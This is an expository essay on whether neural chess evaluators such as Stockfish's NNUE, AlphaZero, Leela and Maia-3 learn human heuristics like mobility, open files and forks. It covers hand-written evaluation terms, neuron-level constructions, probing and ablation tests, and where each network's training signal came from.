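# Do Chess Networks Rediscover Human Heuristics? Mobility, Open Files and Forks in Learned Evaluators

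## How chess programs score a position

A chess program picks its move by searching ahead through continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. For decades people wrote the scoring rules by hand, based on ordinary chess teaching such as keeping pieces mobile, putting rooks on open files and making threats. The strongest programs now score positions with neural networks that learn from data. This raises the questions of whether those networks have learned the same rules, and what someone trying to understand a network could learn from finding them there.

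Rules of this kind are heuristics, meaning they are usually but not always right. They are needed because nobody can calculate chess to the end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated the number of lines from the starting position at about 10^120. A program therefore looks ahead some number of moves and then judges the position it reaches. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, calls these steps search and evaluation. In the simplest kind of search, the program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

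### The hand-written evaluation

Shannon proposed a crude score, positive when White is better:

score = material difference − 0.5 × weak-pawn difference + 0.1 × mobility difference + further terms

Each difference is White's figure minus Black's. A queen adds 9 to a side's material, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king adds 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Weak pawns are those that are doubled, backward or isolated, and mobility here is the number of legal moves. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

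Seventy years later Stockfish, a free program that has topped most rating lists, still used a formula of this shape. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe it as a weighted sum,

E(s) = w1·c1(s) + w2·c2(s) + … + wN·cN(s),

where s is the position, each c is a function that turns one chess notion into a number, and each w is its weight. They list thirteen notions: material, imbalance, winnable, passed pawns, mobility, king safety, threats, space, and one each for the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. All thirteen weights are 1.0, which looks odd until one opens the program. The tuned numbers sit inside the functions.

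Those numbers are public in the source code of Stockfish 12, which the Linux distribution Debian archives. Nearly every bonus has one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blends the two according to how much material remains. The values are in internal units, which the program divides by the value of an endgame pawn before printing a score.

Material is the total value of the pieces, with an adjustment for the square each piece stands on. Mobility is the number of squares a side's pieces can move to. Stockfish leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack and a few occupied by the side's own king, queen or stuck pawns, but it still counts squares attacked by an enemy bishop. The bonus flattens out as the number of squares grows. In the middlegame, a knight scores −62 units with no squares, −12 with two and +33 with all eight, so the first two squares matter far more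 than the last two.

An open file is a column of the board with no pawns on it, and a half-open file has only the opponent's pawns. Stockfish 12 gives a rook on an open file 48 units in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame, against 19 and 7 on a half-open one. A rook on an open file usually has more squares to move to, so it tends to score for mobility too. Shannon had already called the advice about open files part of the more general principle of mobility.

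The threats term adds points for attacks on enemy pieces, depending on which piece attacks which. A knight or bishop attacking a rook, for example, adds 89 units in the middlegame. The space term counts safe squares on the four central files behind or around a player's own front line, and no longer applies once the players have exchanged enough pieces. King safety is the most elaborate term. The code adds up dangers such as weak squares near the king and checks the opponent could safely give, and subtracts a large amount if the opponent has no queen. It then squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the penalty. A danger of 1,000 lowers the middlegame score by 244 units, and a danger of 2,000 lowers it by 976.

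The formula is a plain sum only at the top level. The functions inside it are nonlinear and affect one another. For example, king danger depends partly on the difference in mobility between the two sides. The "winnable" term then rescales the endgame part of the total to allow for positions that are hard to win even with extra material.

### A fork, and a position worked through

In a fork, one piece attacks two or more enemy targets at once. In the diagrams, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (n or N is a knight, since K is the king). White is to move in the position on the left. On the right, the knight has moved from d5 to c7, where it attacks the king on e8 and the rook on a8.

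```
   Before                      After

8  r . b . k . . .          8  r . b . k . . .
7  p p . . . p p p          7  p p N . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .          6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . N . . . .          5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .          4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .          3  . . . . . . . .
2  P . . . . P P P          2  P . . . . P P P
1  . . . R . . K .          1  . . . R . . K .
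   a b c d e f g h             a b c d e f g h
```

As an example, a formula with only three terms can score the left-hand position. The weights are illustrative and not taken from any program. Material uses the textbook values (rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), and mobility counts the squares that knights, bishops and rooks can reach, excluding those attacked by enemy pawns.

| Term | White | Black | Difference | Illustrative weight | Contribution |
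| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 12 | 13 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mobility | 14 | 5 | +9 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| Rooks on open files | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | | | | | −0.30 |

White's knight has six safe squares and White's rook has eight. Black's bishop has four, and Black's rook, shut in at a8, has one. White's activity makes up for most of the missing pawn, but the total still favours Black by 0.30.

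In fact White is winning. The knight's move to c7 gives check, and no black piece can capture it. White's rook on the open d-file covers d7 and d8, so the king can go only to e7 or f8. The knight then takes Black's rook. At that point material is 12 against 8, mobility is 13 against 4, and the same formula gives a total of +4.70. A program with no rule for forks finds this one by trying White's move, each of Black's replies and White's next move, and then scoring the resulting positions.

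Shannon deliberately left forks out of his list of evaluation terms because he thought that working through specific moves handled them better. The Stockfish 12 code in Debian's archive has no fork term either, though a fork can still raise the score. The threats function adds a bonus for each enemy piece that a knight or bishop attacks, so two rooks attacked by one knight bring the same bonus as two rooks attacked separately by a knight and a bishop. There is also a small bonus (16 units in the middlegame) for a safe square from which a knight could attack the queen next move. The function runs only when the side to move is not in check, so it never scores the position on the right. It also never scores a royal fork, an attack on king and queen together, because the fork gives check and the search has to resolve it.

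### Networks in place of the formula

A hand-written formula can contain only what somebody has managed to put into words. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with one of Shredder's bad positional moves, hoping to fix the cause, and the player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

A neural network avoids the difficulty because nobody has to state the rule. The network is a series of layers, each made up of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every position. The neurons' outputs for a particular position are called its activations, and they change with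 the position.

Stockfish's network is called NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network, and was first developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes an early version. It starts from piece-square inputs, which are 1 when a given piece stands on a given square and 0 otherwise, and pairs each with the square of a king, so that "white knight on d5" is a different input when White's king is on g1 than when it is on c1. This gives 41,024 inputs from the point of view of each king. In the left-hand position above, only 13 inputs in each set would be 1, one for every piece on the board that is not a king. No input directly encodes mobility, open files or forks, so if the network uses these notions, it has to compute them from the placement of the pieces.

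The first layer turns each set of inputs into 256 numbers. The resulting 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 neurons to produce a single score for the side to move. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the rest of the network has 17,500. This lopsided shape makes NNUE fast. When the knight goes from d5 to c7, only two inputs change in each set, so for each set the program subtracts one column of weights and adds another, then reruns only the small layers. Later versions are larger but keep this shape. One in Stockfish's *nnue architecture* file has a first layer 3,072 wide, followed by layers of 15 and 32.

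NNUE replaces only the evaluation. Stockfish still runs alpha-beta search, a version of the procedure described earlier that skips lines which cannot affect the choice of move. It uses the network to score the positions where the search stops. According to cp4space, the change cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions a second to about 50 million.

The exchange made the program stronger. Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, reports a test of 60,000 fast games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo. Elo is the rating scale of chess, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts ratings at roughly 500 for weak players and 3000 for the strongest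 humans.

Stockfish at first kept its old hand-written formula alongside the network. On the day the network was added, a developer proposed using it only when material was fairly balanced, because it ran more slowly than the formula, according to the log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020). Stockfish 12, released later that year, followed this principle. In lopsided positions it started with the formula and switched to the network if the resulting score was close. Version 16.1 removed the formula in 2024 and added a second network for positions that are easily decided, according to the Stockfish release notes for that version.

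DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a network that takes a position and produces a value, which estimates how the game will end, and a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move. The program combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that look most promising given the policy and the values found so far. Leela Chess Zero, its open-source counterpart, has the same two outputs and uses the same type of search. In cp4space's comparison, Leela evaluated about 40,000 positions a second and Stockfish evaluated more than a thousand times as many, but Leela's network was far larger and did more computation on each position.

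Leela has since adopted the design that Monroe and colleagues call Chessformer, and they report a gain of over 100 Elo from it. Chessformer is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it processes the board as 64 squares. Each square starts as a list of numbers recording which piece is there now and which was there in each of the previous seven positions.

Information then moves between squares through attention heads. For each square, a head computes how much to draw from each of the 64 squares and mixes their information in those proportions. Monroe and colleagues show one example with a white rook on c1. One part of the head's calculation favours important pieces anywhere on the board, another favours squares a rook's move away, and their sum favours a pinned black knight on c5. They picked this example for display, so it shows how a head can work but not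 how many heads are this easy to interpret.

The same group used Chessformer to build Maia-3, which predicts the moves people will play. Its inputs are the 64 squares, their recent history and both players' ratings. It outputs a score for every move, in a grid of starting squares by destination squares, and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It does not use search. On a test set of 884,049 positions from online games, its largest version predicted the move the human chose 57.1% of the time. Because the goal is to predict human moves rather than good ones, if players of a given rating usually overlook a fork, the correct output is the move that overlooks it.

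## What would count as rediscovering a heuristic

Someone who looks inside one of these networks and reports that it has learned to value rooks on open files could be making any of five claims:

- The weights look like the heuristic. Some part of the network has positive weights for rooks on a file and negative weights for pawns on the same file.
- A simple formula can decode the concept from the activations. Given the network's internal numbers for a position, the formula gives the right answer about whether a rook stands on an open file.
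- The output correlates with the concept. Positions with such a rook tend to get higher scores.
- The network uses the concept causally. Altering the activations that carry the concept alters the score or the choice of move.
- The network's version applies in the same cases as the human rule. It treats a file as open when a chess player would, and not otherwise.

Each of these needs different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. A picture of the weights shows at most a resemblance to a heuristic. To show that a network uses something, an experimenter has to change it, for example by removing one component's contribution and seeing what happens to the output (ablation).

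*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, a function could return 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, Shannon's count of legal moves and Stockfish's count of safe squares are different concepts of mobility, so a network could match one but not the other.

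### Rooks on open files

A single neuron reading piece-square inputs can approximate the open-file rule. It would have a weight of +1 for a white rook on any square of the d-file and −1 for a pawn of either colour there, and it would output max(0, sum). This works for one rook but fails when the file has two white rooks and one pawn.

| On the d-file | Output, pawn weight −1 | Output, pawn weight −2 |
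| --- | --- | --- |
| One rook, no pawns | 1 | 1 |
| One rook, one pawn | 0 | 0 |
| Two rooks, no pawns | 2 | 2 |
| Two rooks, one pawn | 1 (false positive) | 0 |
| Two rooks, two pawns | 0 | 0 |

Pawn weights of −2 remove the error, but a third white rook, which White can get only by promoting a pawn, would bring it back. Weights of −7 are enough for any position, since a file with a pawn on it has room for at most seven rooks.

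Two neurons per file can exactly reproduce Stockfish 12's middlegame bonus for rooks on half-open and open files. One has negative weights only for White's own pawns, so it is active on both kinds of file. The other has negative weights for both sides' pawns, so it is active only on open files. The next layer multiplies the first neuron's output by 19 and the second's by 29, so a rook earns 19 units on a half-open file and 48 on an open one. White's rooks need only 16 such neurons for the whole board.

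The same neuron can show how the five claims come apart.

Suppose the neuron's constant is −3 instead of 0. The weights are unchanged and still look like the heuristic, but the sum can't rise above zero unless four white rooks stand on the d-file, so in practice the neuron always outputs 0. If no other neuron in the layer treats d-file pawns differently from other pawns, nobody can decode the concept from the layer's activations.

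If the constant is set back to 0 but the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 0, a probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a concept from activations, would easily find the open file, but the file would not affect the score. Something similar happened with material in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues could recover each player's piece count from every layer at every stage of training, as expected, since the input lists the pieces. But when they fitted a formula to the network's value output, material began to matter only after about 16,000 of the million training steps.

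An output can also correlate with open files when nothing in the program checks for them. Without its open-file term, the three-term formula from the worked example scores only material and mobility. White's rook on d1 can reach eight squares. Moving White's pawn from a2 to d2 cuts that to five, so the score falls by 0.15. Someone who made only this edit might conclude that the formula rewards open files. If the pawn stays on a2 and White's knight moves from d5 to d2 instead, the score also falls by 0.15, because the knight still has six safe squares but blocks the rook as much as the pawn did. The file still has no pawns on it, so an open-file rule would give its full bonus.

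A network's score can depend on a neuron that doesn't cover the same positions as the human heuristic. If the earlier neuron with pawn weights of −1 adds its output to White's score, ablating it would lower the score whenever it is active, so the network does use it. But the neuron also raises the score when two rooks are stuck behind a pawn, which is not an open file. Tests limited to positions with one rook per file would miss this difference.

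The stronger claims don't always imply the weaker ones, though. A network could use a concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, and then no picture of its weights would show a recognizable pattern.

### Separate tests for encoding and use

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence for more than one claim about a network that plays Hex. In this board game, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. The study examined a network trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board and looked for nine patterns that people teach to new players. One example is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two separate ways to connect, so if an opponent blocks one, the other is still open.

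Lovering and colleagues first trained probes on a Hex-playing network, using 2,500 boards for each pattern. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of Hex, and trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. The difference in accuracy measures how much better the network represents the real patterns than the scrambled ones. But as they point out, a network may encode information that it doesn't use. So they also built 100 boards for each pattern on which a player wins by knowing how to use the pattern and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the probes were accurate and the network could use all the patterns that help a player connect.

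This is decent evidence that the network encodes the patterns and can play them. It doesn't show that the encoding the probes found produces the moves, a limitation Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't check whether the network misplayed the same boards on which it misread a pattern. They also note that a player could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by following one rule, to interrupt an opponent's chain when it is about to win. They reply that performance differed somewhat between patterns, and that interrupting the chain would still require the pattern in question. The first reply is weak, because they also describe the performance levels as similar.

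Testing for causal use is hard in chess because changing one concept often changes others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. An experimenter who moves the queen so that the opponent can't capture it also puts the king in check. Altering the network's activations avoids editing the board and tests the part of the network that seems to carry the concept. But the altered activations may be unlike any that a real position produces, and what the later layers compute from them may be meaningless.

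### Royal forks

A fork detector needs a conjunction, since three pieces have to be in the right places at once. For example, a white knight on e6 forks a black king on g7 and a black queen on d8. A neuron with a weight of +1 for each of these three inputs and a constant of −2 outputs max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 when all three are present and 0 when any is missing.

That neuron recognises one fork. A knight that attacks n squares from where it stands can make n(n − 1) royal forks, because the king can be on any of the n squares and the queen on any of the remaining n − 1.

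| Squares the knight attacks (n) | Board squares with that n | Placements, n × (n − 1) each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 | 20 | 240 |
| 6 | 16 | 480 |
| 8 | 16 | 896 |
| Total | 64 | 1,672 |

Using one neuron for each placement would take 1,672 neurons for White's knights alone, but the early NNUE had only 256 in its first layer for each king's point of view. Sharing neurons between placements reduces the number to 64, one for each square a knight can stand on. The neuron for a knight on e6 can have a weight of +1 for the black king on any of the eight squares the knight attacks, and +1 for a black queen on any of them. Since there is only one black king, if Black also has only one queen, the neuron is active exactly when the knight forks the two. With two black queens, it could be active without a fork of king and queen. Heavier weights for the knight and king,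 with a lower constant to match, would fix this, as they did for the doubled rooks.

Detecting a fork takes even fewer neurons with the early NNUE's king-paired inputs, which give each neuron a separate set of weights for each square the king might be on. Wherever Black's king stands, at most eight squares are a knight's move away. Eight neurons are therefore enough, each assigned to a different one of those squares and active if a white knight there also attacks the queen. Later Stockfish networks have inputs for some pairs of pieces on particular squares, according to the code change quoted in TalkChess' *Stockfish TI is coming*. In those networks, a fork is two pairs that include the same knight.

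A neuron shared across too many knight squares can signal forks that don't exist. Suppose one neuron detects forks by knights on both e6 and b2, with weights for the targets of each. It is then also active when the knight is on b2, the king on g7 and the queen on d8, where there is no fork. A trained network could tolerate such mistakes if they were rare or if other neurons compensated for them. Its fork detector would then work most of the time, but its errors would make no sense to a chess player.

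Whether a network has rediscovered a heuristic also depends on which rule counts as the human one. All of these neurons are active even when Black can take the knight. Such a position meets the definition of a fork, but a player would not value it. Negative weights for black pawns on d7 and f7 account for captures by pawns. A black bishop on c8 is harder to account for, because it can take the knight on e6 only if d7 is empty.

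### Mobility

Whether a piece blocks a line depends on what else is on the line, and this makes mobility harder to express than open files. For a rook on a1, let o_k be 1 if the square a_k is occupied and 0 if it is empty. The number of squares the rook attacks up the a-file is

N = Σ (j = 2 to 8) Π (k = 2 to j − 1) (1 − o_k)

Each term of the sum is 1 if the rook attacks a_j and 0 otherwise. The rook always attacks a2, so the first product has nothing in it and equals 1. Written out, the sum is

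N = 1 + (1 − o_2) + (1 − o_2)(1 − o_3) + … + (1 − o_2)(1 − o_3)…(1 − o_7)

For example, if a4 is the first occupied square, the first three terms are 1 and the rest are 0, so the rook attacks a2, a3 and a4.

No weighted sum of piece-square inputs equals N, and four positions are enough to prove it. Leave the rest of the file empty and vary only a2 and a3, using the same two blocking pieces throughout:

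| a2 | a3 | Squares attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Empty | 7 |
| Empty | Occupied | 2 |
| Occupied | Empty | 1 |
| Occupied | Occupied | 1 |

In a weighted sum, a piece on a3 changes the total by the same amount whatever is on a2. But that piece reduces the rook's mobility by five squares if a2 is empty and by none if a2 is occupied. For a weighted sum to fit, the top and bottom rows would have to add up to the same number as the two middle rows, but the outer rows add up to 8 and the middle rows to 3.

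A layer of neurons avoids this problem. The product (1 − o_2)…(1 − o_(j−1)) equals max(0, 1 − o_2 − … − o_(j−1)), which one neuron can compute, because both are 1 when every square between a1 and aj is empty and 0 otherwise. Replacing the 1 in the max with an input for the rook on a1 makes the neuron inactive when the rook isn't there. Six of these neurons, plus the rook's own input for a2, give the exact count up the a-file.

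Doing this for White's rooks on every square takes more neurons. From any of the 64 squares, a rook has 14 squares on its lines, which makes 896 pairs, of which 224 are adjacent squares with nothing in between. The other 672 pairs need one neuron each, or half as many neurons if each serves rooks at both ends of the line, with blocker weights of −2 to prevent the doubled-rooks mistake. Bishops and queens need their own neurons. Stockfish's flattening bonus then needs at least one more layer, because it depends on each piece's total. A cleverer scheme might use fewer neurons, but mobility clearly takes much more work to compute than open files, so an approximation makes sense for a small network.

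Knights are the difficult case because nothing blocks them, so the number of squares a knight attacks depends only on where it stands, from two in a corner to eight near the centre. A table with one weight per square can express this count exactly. If a network gives knights a bonus in the centre, the bonus could reflect mobility or only centrality, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

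Rooks provide a limited test of whether mobility explains a bonus for central squares, because a rook attacks 14 squares from anywhere on an empty board. A central bonus for rooks as well as knights would suggest that mobility doesn't fully explain it.

A better check changes how many safe squares a knight has without moving the knight. In the left-hand diagram of the worked example, White's knight on d5 has six safe squares, because Black's pawns cover b6 and f6. Moving Black's pawn from g7 to g6 makes f6 safe, which gives the knight seven. No other knight, bishop or rook gains or loses a square. An evaluation that counts safe squares should therefore rate White's knight slightly higher, while a bonus for standing on d5 stays the same. The pawn move also changes the shelter around Black's king, which could affect a real network's evaluation, so the experimenter would need many such edits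 in different settings.

### Where the network got it from

Even if all five claims hold, "rediscovery" also implies that the network arrived at the rule without being given it. A network can receive a human rule through the scores it learns to predict, the games it learns from, or its inputs. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) mentions an early example of the last kind, a 1995 program called NeuroChess, whose inputs included the number of weak pawns. Finding the concept of weak pawns in that network would not be evidence of rediscovery.

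| Network | What it learned from | Would a match be rediscovery? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Results and search choices from games against itself | Yes |
| Stockfish's first network (2020) | Scores from the hand-written evaluation after a search | No for mobility and open files; partly for forks |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish | Unclear, since the sources are mixed |
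| Stockfish 19 | Hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network | Mostly, but at second hand from Leela; no for anything supplied as an input |
| Maia-3 | Moves and results of human games | No |

AlphaZero is the clearest case because people supplied the rules of chess and the design of the system, but no human games. As McGrath and colleagues describe it, the network starts with random weights and plays itself, running 800 search simulations per move. It learns to predict who won and which moves the search preferred. Its inputs are the placement of the pieces, recent positions, castling rights, whose turn it is and some counters.

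Researchers can also repeat self-play training and see what stays the same. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts developed very similarly in a second run, but the choice of opening moves was less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, networks from two of four runs put about 90% probability on one standard reply for Black, and the other two put nearly as much on a different one. A rule probably reflects something about chess if it appears in every run, but may owe more to chance if it appears in only half.

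Stockfish's announcement describes training its first network on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Maharaj and colleagues specify that the target was the output, at that depth, of the classical evaluation, which humans wrote. If the network values mobility and open files as that formula did, it has learned those heuristics from the formula rather than rediscovered them.

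Forks are different because search supplies part of the training signal. In the worked example, looking ahead through the fork changed the score from −0.30 to +4.70. A network trained on the second score would learn that the position is good for White without being given a definition of a fork. It would have inferred a pattern from the consequences found by the search. This would be only partial rediscovery, because the score for those consequences still depends on the formula's human-chosen piece values.

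The source of the training scores then changed. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data, and the release notes for Stockfish 14 describe a mixture of positions scored by each program. For Stockfish 19, the developers had a strong Leela network rescore all the training positions. Monroe and colleagues explain that Leela, like AlphaZero, began with random weights and improved through self-play, so the scores no longer come from the hand-written formula. A match between Stockfish's network and a human heuristic would therefore mostly be evidence about what Leela had learned. Developers also put some chess knowledge back in through the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, so a match on those notions would be little evidence of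 rediscovery.

Maia-3 learned from human blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Many of the players had been told to put their rooks on open files. Monroe and colleagues found internal features in Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins. This helps explain how the network represents human play, but it can't show that a network would discover forks and pins on its own.

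A network whose teacher lacks the concept would settle the matter more directly. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, come close to this in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They trained a small NNUE on data derived from an evaluation that was only a table of values for each piece on each square. The new network won 65% of its games against the old evaluation, and they write that it had a much better understanding of piece mobility.

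That would be a striking result if it held up, but the evidence is their impression of the playing style. They didn't measure mobility in the network's scores or activations. Their account also doesn't make clear whether the network learned to predict the table's immediate scores or scores after a search. Training on immediate scores would teach it nothing about mobility, since a network that predicted them perfectly would just reproduce the table. Scores after a search could have carried some information about mobility, as they can about forks.

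The choice of training positions also matters. Tan and Watkinson Medina removed every position with a king in check and every position where a search changed the score by more than 70 hundredths of a pawn, including those where a knight was about to fork a king and rook. They found that training went badly without this filtering. A network trained this way would get almost no examples of forks, so it would gain little from devoting neurons to them. If a probe then failed to find forks, that could be because the search was already handling them.

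## Learned feature weights and tests on altered positions

Researchers can get some of the evidence without looking inside a network, from programs that learned only how much weight to give features people had chosen, and from experiments that alter a position and compare the scores.

### Learning what the pieces are worth

Beal and Smith (1997) had a program learn the values of the pieces by playing against itself. Smith (1999) gives a full account in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. The program's evaluation counted only material, and all five piece values started at 1. The program used an S-shaped curve, P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to convert the material score v into a predicted chance of winning, so equal material gave 0.5.

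Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction in a game with the next one. If the prediction rises, the earlier ones were probably too low, so the program shifts its weights to raise them. The adjustment to a weight w after move t is

Δw = α × (P_(t+1) − P_t) × Σ (k = 1 to t) λ^(t − k) × ∂P_k/∂w

The derivative ∂P_k/∂w measures how strongly the prediction at move k depends on that weight. The learning rate α, here 0.05, sets the size of the step, and λ, here 0.95, reduces the adjustment for older positions. For example, if a pawn is worth 0.60 and a side is two pawns ahead, v is 1.2 and P is 0.77. If the next prediction is 0.87, this position alone raises the pawn's value by about 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.36, or 0.002. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the last prediction, so the adjustments depend on who won as well as on later predictions.

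The program searched four half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side) and based each prediction on its score for the position at the end of the best line. It chose at random between moves that led to equal material, so that the games would differ. After 10,000 games, the average values from five runs were 1 for a pawn, 2.72 for a knight, 3.38 for a bishop, 4.97 for a rook and 11.49 for a queen. With the values from each run, the program scored 58% or 59% in matches against the same program using the textbook values.

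These numbers depend partly on the search. With a search of three half-moves, the knight came out at 1.75 and the queen at 8.08. Smith thinks this is probably because stopping after an odd or even number of half-moves biases the evaluation towards one side. When moves were chosen entirely at random, the program learned nothing useful.

The program discovered the order of the pieces' values itself, including that a rook is worth more than a bishop, but people had decided that it should count pieces.

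Smith also let a piece's value depend on how close it was to the centre, which bears on the earlier question of whether mobility explains a bonus for central squares. With a pawn on its starting square worth 1, a knight was worth 2.86 on the edge and 4.01 on the four central squares. A rook's value rose from 5.21 to 5.86, even though a rook is equally mobile anywhere on an empty board. Mobility may still explain this rise, because most of it came from moving one step in from the edge, where rooks start the game shut in by their own pieces.

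When each square had its own weight, rooks scored best on the central files and the seventh rank, which is what beginners are taught. Each weight reflects only how useful a rook tends to be on that square, so it can't account for whether the file is open in a given position.

The program with these square weights scored 97% against the same program without them. A program with random square weights also beat the one without, scoring 71%, likely because of mobility. The more moves a player has, the higher the best of their random scores tends to be, so the search favours positions with many moves. Mobility can therefore affect play even when the evaluation doesn't measure it. The learned weights added more than this effect, since they scored 93% against the random ones.

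### KnightCap

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, applied almost the same method to a much richer evaluation. Their program, KnightCap, played people and other programs on an internet chess server. It started with piece values of 1, 4, 4, 6 and 12 and every other weight at zero. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in three days and 308 games. Two repeat runs ended at a similar level.

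The starting values mattered a lot. When all the weights started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. Self-play also did badly, and after 600 games against itself, KnightCap scored 11% against the version trained online. Smith objects that KnightCap always played its top choice, so its games against itself were nearly all alike. He adds that zero is an easy starting point to improve on, given how well even random positional weights do.

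KnightCap's features were built in, so its gain in rating shows that they were useful and that the program could find good weights for them, but not that it rediscovered them. The published list includes each piece's number of moves, its number of safe moves, the square each rook stands on, and threats. KnightCap could still learn how the value of mobility changes with the number of moves, because it had a separate weight for each number up to a cap of ten. If those weights had flattened out like Stockfish's mobility bonus, that shape would have been learned. The list has no open-file term, so KnightCap could reward an open file only indirectly, for example through the rook's extra moves.

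A learned weight also depends on what other features are available. Smith complains that KnightCap's table for rooks showed little except a heavy penalty for staying on their starting squares, which Baxter and colleagues interpreted as a way to encourage castling. But KnightCap had separate terms for mobility and for rooks on the seventh rank, and these may have covered what Smith's table had to represent alone. When two features usually occur together, training can assign the weight to either one, so a small weight doesn't mean that the heuristic is useless.

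Fitting feature weights to the output of a network that never received those features is a better test of rediscovery. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero, and Pálsson and Björnsson did it for Stockfish.

### Pairs of nearly identical positions

In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) trained a network to choose which of two positions is better for White. Its only inputs were piece placement, castling rights and whose turn it was. Each training example paired a position from a game White had won with one from a game White had lost. The games came from a collection of 640,000 played between chess programs, with draws left out. On positions held back from training, the network chose correctly 98.0% of the time.

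To find out what DeepChess had learned, David and colleagues built pairs of positions that were almost the same, except that only one had a certain feature. They began with missing pieces and went on to king safety, the bishop pair (having both bishops), mobility, passed pawns (with no enemy pawn able to stop them), and several others. They report that DeepChess had learned all of these well.

This is the right kind of test, but the paper reports neither success rates nor the number of pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time. A correct choice also shows only which position the network rated higher, not by how much. The network learned only from game results, but most of the programs that played those games had hand-written evaluations, so human rules helped decide which positions it saw.

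David and colleagues also found that DeepChess often picked a position with better attacking chances over one with an extra pawn or two. They contrast this with ordinary programs, which add up weighted features. But a weighted sum can make the same choice if the other features outweigh the extra material. In the three-term formula from the worked example, White's mobility and open file together made up for 0.70 of a missing pawn. To show that DeepChess combined features in a way a sum can't, they would have needed to vary two features separately and together.

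### Removing pieces

Another approach is to remove a piece and see how much the score changes. Spinnato does this in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. If we start with only the two kings and add the other pieces one at a time, each piece gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives. That change depends on which pieces are already there, so a piece's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

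Spinnato's simplest example has two white rooks against a black queen, and Stockfish scores it as level. The scores are converted to White's chance of winning with p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368s)), where s is in hundredths of a pawn. For the rook on e4, the calculation is:

| Already on the board with the kings | White's chance before | After adding the rook | Change | Orders (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
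| Nothing | 50.0% | 98.3% | +48.3 | 2 |
| Other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | +1.7 | 1 |
| Queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | +26.0 | 1 |
| Other rook and queen | 28.3% | 50.0% | +21.7 | 2 |

The average is about 28 percentage points. The other rook gets the same, and the queen gets −56, so the three cancel out.

In another example, White's rook on b2 gets 56 points and Black's rook on b5 gets 32. Spinnato attributes the difference to Black's rook having little mobility and few open files. The mobility explanation fits, since White's rook can move to eight squares and Black's to four. Open files explain the difference less well, because White's rook is behind its own pawn on b3, though it could move sideways to an open file. The averaging also makes the result less precise, because many of the averaged boards lack the pawns that restrict Black's rook, so its score partly reflects mobility it doesn't have in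 this position.

The number of boards doubles with each additional piece, and Spinnato gives about 14 pieces besides the kings as the practical limit. Some boards are illegal, so the method switches whose turn it is and, if the board is still illegal, scores it as a draw.

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, use a simpler definition, which removes one piece from the full position:

value of piece x = E(P) − E(P without x)

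Here E is Stockfish 17's score after a search 20 half-moves deep. The researchers calculated about 12 million of these values from 533,540 positions in grandmaster games played in 2023, then trained networks to predict them. On games held back from training, a network that knew only a piece's type, colour and square was off by an average of 0.78 pawns. One that also received a summary of the whole board was off by 0.65 pawns. So the surrounding pieces matter, but most of the error remained.

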